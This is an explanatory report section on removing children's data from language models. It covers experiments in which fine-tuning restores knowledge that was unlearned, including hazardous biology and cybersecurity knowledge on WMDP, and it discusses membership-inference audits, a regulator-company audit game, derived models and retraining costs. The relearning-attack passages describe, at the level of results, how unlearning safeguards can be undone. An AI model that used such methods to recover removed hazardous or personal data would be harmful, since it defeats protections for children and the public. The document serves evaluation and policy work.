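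More recent experiments still find that models can recover unlearned knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, that had undergone various unlearning methods. It measured their accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. One leading method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of a topic. A modest amount of relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 points after an improved version of it. Some versions resisted the attack, but mostly because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities.

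*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on a few forgotten or related examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while training on unrelated examples did not. Attacks that used only biology questions also restored some knowledge of cybersecurity. If personal data behaves the same way, someone could recover what a model had learned about one child by training it on facts about others.

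The test closest to children's data is TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. *BLADE* (2026) introduced an unlearning method and tested it on TOFU with models of 1 billion and 3 billion weights. In one comparison on the larger model, the method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that rewarded both forgetting the chosen authors and answering other questions well. The best rival, PDU, scored 0.83. Both methods did worse after the researchers trained the unlearned models on the deleted material for one more pass.

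Attacks that fine-tune an unlearned model on the deleted answers can exaggerate the danger, because the model will learn some of those answers even if it retained nothing. A fair test applies the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the deleted data. If the unlearned model learns the answers faster, it had retained some information about them.

Some unlearning methods resist relearning better than others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains that most methods change the largest patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily reverses. Its own method also changes smaller patterns, and those changes mostly survived further training. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the attacked model recovered markedly less of the removed knowledge.

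The risk also depends on who has access to the weights. Someone who chats with a model on the developer's servers can't retrain it unless the developer sells retraining as a service, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Under the EDPB's test for anonymity, the same unlearning method might therefore be adequate for a closed model but not for an open one.

### Checking that the data is gone

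An auditor can use a membership inference test to check whether a model was trained on a particular message. Models usually predict text they have trained on better than similar text they have not. The auditor measures how well the model predicts the message, then compares the result with those expected from models trained with and without that message.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a demanding test of unlearning methods called U-LiRA. Researchers train many models on different selections of data and use the method to unlearn the same records from each. They then check whether an attacker can tell the models' responses to forgotten records from their responses to records the models never saw. If the unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker would be right only half the time. For a large language model, training so many copies would cost far more than the retraining the developer was trying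 to avoid.

Passing such a test may not mean much either, because a developer could pass by ruining its model. A model that answers at random treats forgotten and unseen records alike. Georgiev and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the unlearned model with retrained ones, but that again requires retraining. The auditor also needs a copy of the child's message, which is the same obstacle as with Amazon's deleted recordings.

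Inspecting a model's weights doesn't show whether children's data has been removed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can produce the same model. In the puzzle app, a weight of 1.82 could come from the two children's records, or from a single adult who took 9.2 minutes over a 10-piece puzzle. A company could therefore leave its model unchanged and correctly say that it might have come from lawful data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the company followed a particular procedure designed to allow outside inspection.

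A log like Abdullah X's would suit this kind of audit. The auditor could confirm that the new list of training examples contains none of the flagged accounts, then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training between two saved copies of the model to see whether the weights match. This would take a small fraction of the computation of a full replay. Abdullah X warns that a dishonest company controlling both the log and the codes that protect it could forge them, so the company would have to deposit the codes with an outsider during training.

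Regulators could also use planted records to check whether data has been removed. Mercuri and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave some training examples a distinctive mark and a special label that a model would predict only if it had trained on them. A regulator with test accounts for invented children could similarly have each one repeat a nonsense phrase. If the model could still finish the phrases after the company claimed to have removed under-13s' data, the company would need to explain why. If the model could not finish them, that would prove little, because a model may never memorise a phrase from a handful of accounts.

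*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists model disgorgement and the verification of training data among the unsolved technical problems.

### A proposal for auditing unlearning

Tests that are sometimes wrong can still deter companies if regulators repeat them and punish companies that fail. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) work out how in *Governing AI Forgetting* by modeling an audit as a game between a company and a regulator.

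The company chooses ε, which measures how closely its unlearned model matches a retrained one. A smaller ε means more thorough unlearning but a worse model. In Lin and colleagues' formula, the loss of quality is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the data that the company must remove, so removing wrongly flagged records makes the model worse. If the imagined developer unlearned all 68,000 flagged accounts instead of the 19,000 that belong to children, η would rise from 1.9% to 6.8%, and the loss at the same ε would be almost 13 times as large.

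The regulator chooses how many tests, m, to run. If the company fails any of them, it pays a fine and must unlearn to a minimum standard. With ideal tests, the chance of catching the company is 1 − e^(−mε), where ε is larger when unlearning is more careless. Suppose the fine is worth 20 times the cost of a test, and the regulator wants to maximise fines minus testing costs. If ε is 0.1, it runs seven tests and catches the company half the time. If ε is 0.5, it needs only four or five tests to catch the company 90% of the time. If ε is below 0.05, testing isn't worth the money.

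Lin and colleagues describe an audit paradox. When a company has to remove more data, unlearning reduces the model's quality more, so the company unlearns less thoroughly. That makes violations easier to detect, and if the fine is high enough, the regulator can run fewer tests. They also find that raising the fine eventually stops making much difference.

The paper mainly recommends that regulators announce the number of tests in advance. In simulations, this improved the regulator's overall result by up to 2,549% compared with a conventional audit, and the company's by up to 75%. But the regulator's result includes the fines it collects and the money it saves, as well as how thoroughly the company unlearns. When a regulator cares enough about money, announcing the tests leads to fewer tests and weaker unlearning, which a regulator protecting children has little reason to want.

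The rule that one failed test is enough is also harsh on honest companies. The main analysis assumes tests never raise false alarms. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a company that had retrained from scratch, the company would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests. A regulator could respond to a failed test by inspecting the company's records instead of fining it at once.

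The proposal is far from ready for chatbots. Lin and colleagues based their simulations on a model with 7,850 weights, trained on 1,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. They also assume the company uses a method with a known ε, and developers of large language models don't have such a method.

### Models built from the model

By the time the order arrives, the developer has probably adapted its language model for several products, and customers may have adapted it for theirs. Replacing the original model doesn't change these adapted versions.

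Suppose the maker of the puzzle app fine-tunes its model for adults, starting from the weight of 1.82, and the first adult finishes a 10-piece puzzle in 1 minute. The training rule lowers the weight to 1.738. If the company had started from the retrained weight of 1.1, the same record would have lowered it to 1.09. The gap between the two models was 0.72 before fine-tuning and is about 0.65 after it, so nine-tenths of the first child's influence remains. More adult records would reduce that influence further, but developers usually fine-tune on far less data than they used for the original training.

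Children's data can also spread through a model's answers, because developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. If an old chatbot wrote out a girl's phone number, a search of the new training data could find it. A search can't find subtler influences, because no child wrote the generated sentences. *IDSISA* illustrates the problem on a small scale. It retrains a shard's model using the models from unaffected shards as teachers, which is safe the first time because they never saw the deleted data. But the retrained model has then learned from its teachers' data as well as its own. If somebody later deletes a record from a teacher's shard, the retrained model is affected too, so the method needs extra steps to handle a series of requests.

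| Descendant | Who may hold it | What removing the data would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | Developer or its customers | Repeating the fine-tuning on the cleaned model |
| Model trained on the old model's answers | Developer or a competitor | Generating new answers with the cleaned model and training again |
| Downloaded copy of the weights | Anyone | Cooperation from everyone who has one |

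The developer can repeat its own fine-tuning fairly cheaply if it has kept the datasets. Customers are harder to reach, but licences could require them to switch to the cleaned model by a certain date. The developer can do little about downloaded copies beyond taking the model off hosting sites, as Runway did when it removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Before deletion starts, the regulator would therefore need a list of the models, which the Edmodo order lacked, and a list of the customers that received the weights.

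The Kurbo wording would cover the fine-tuned versions. It less clearly covers a model trained on another model's answers, because the new model's developer used those answers and not the children's conversations. A court that wanted to include such models would do better to name them in its order.

### What the order would cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. In 2022, Mercuri and colleagues wrote that training a modern model could take several weeks and cost millions of dollars. Developers of leading models have since used much more computing power. Bogen and colleagues write that retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively expensive.

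Suppose the imagined developer's final training run cost $100 million. Retraining would then cost more than $5,000 for each of the 19,000 children it had found, compared with a penalty of about $81 per child in the Kurbo case. Replaying a logged run would save almost nothing, because the children's records are scattered throughout it. The developer would also have to repeat its safety tests and rebuild its other products. A 90-day deadline like Kurbo's could be too short. Because of these costs, the proportionality debate matters much more for a language model than for a diet app.

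Most of the cost comes from having to retrain right away, though. A developer that plans to train a successor from scratch within a year will spend the $100 million anyway, and leaving out 68,000 accounts adds only the cost of finding them. A court could order it to stop using the flagged conversations immediately, filter the current model's answers, keep the data out of the successor, and delete the current model when the successor is ready. The successor would have to start from random weights and learn nothing from the old model's answers. The developer would keep earning money from the old model until the switch, so the court might want to add a penalty for each month of delay.
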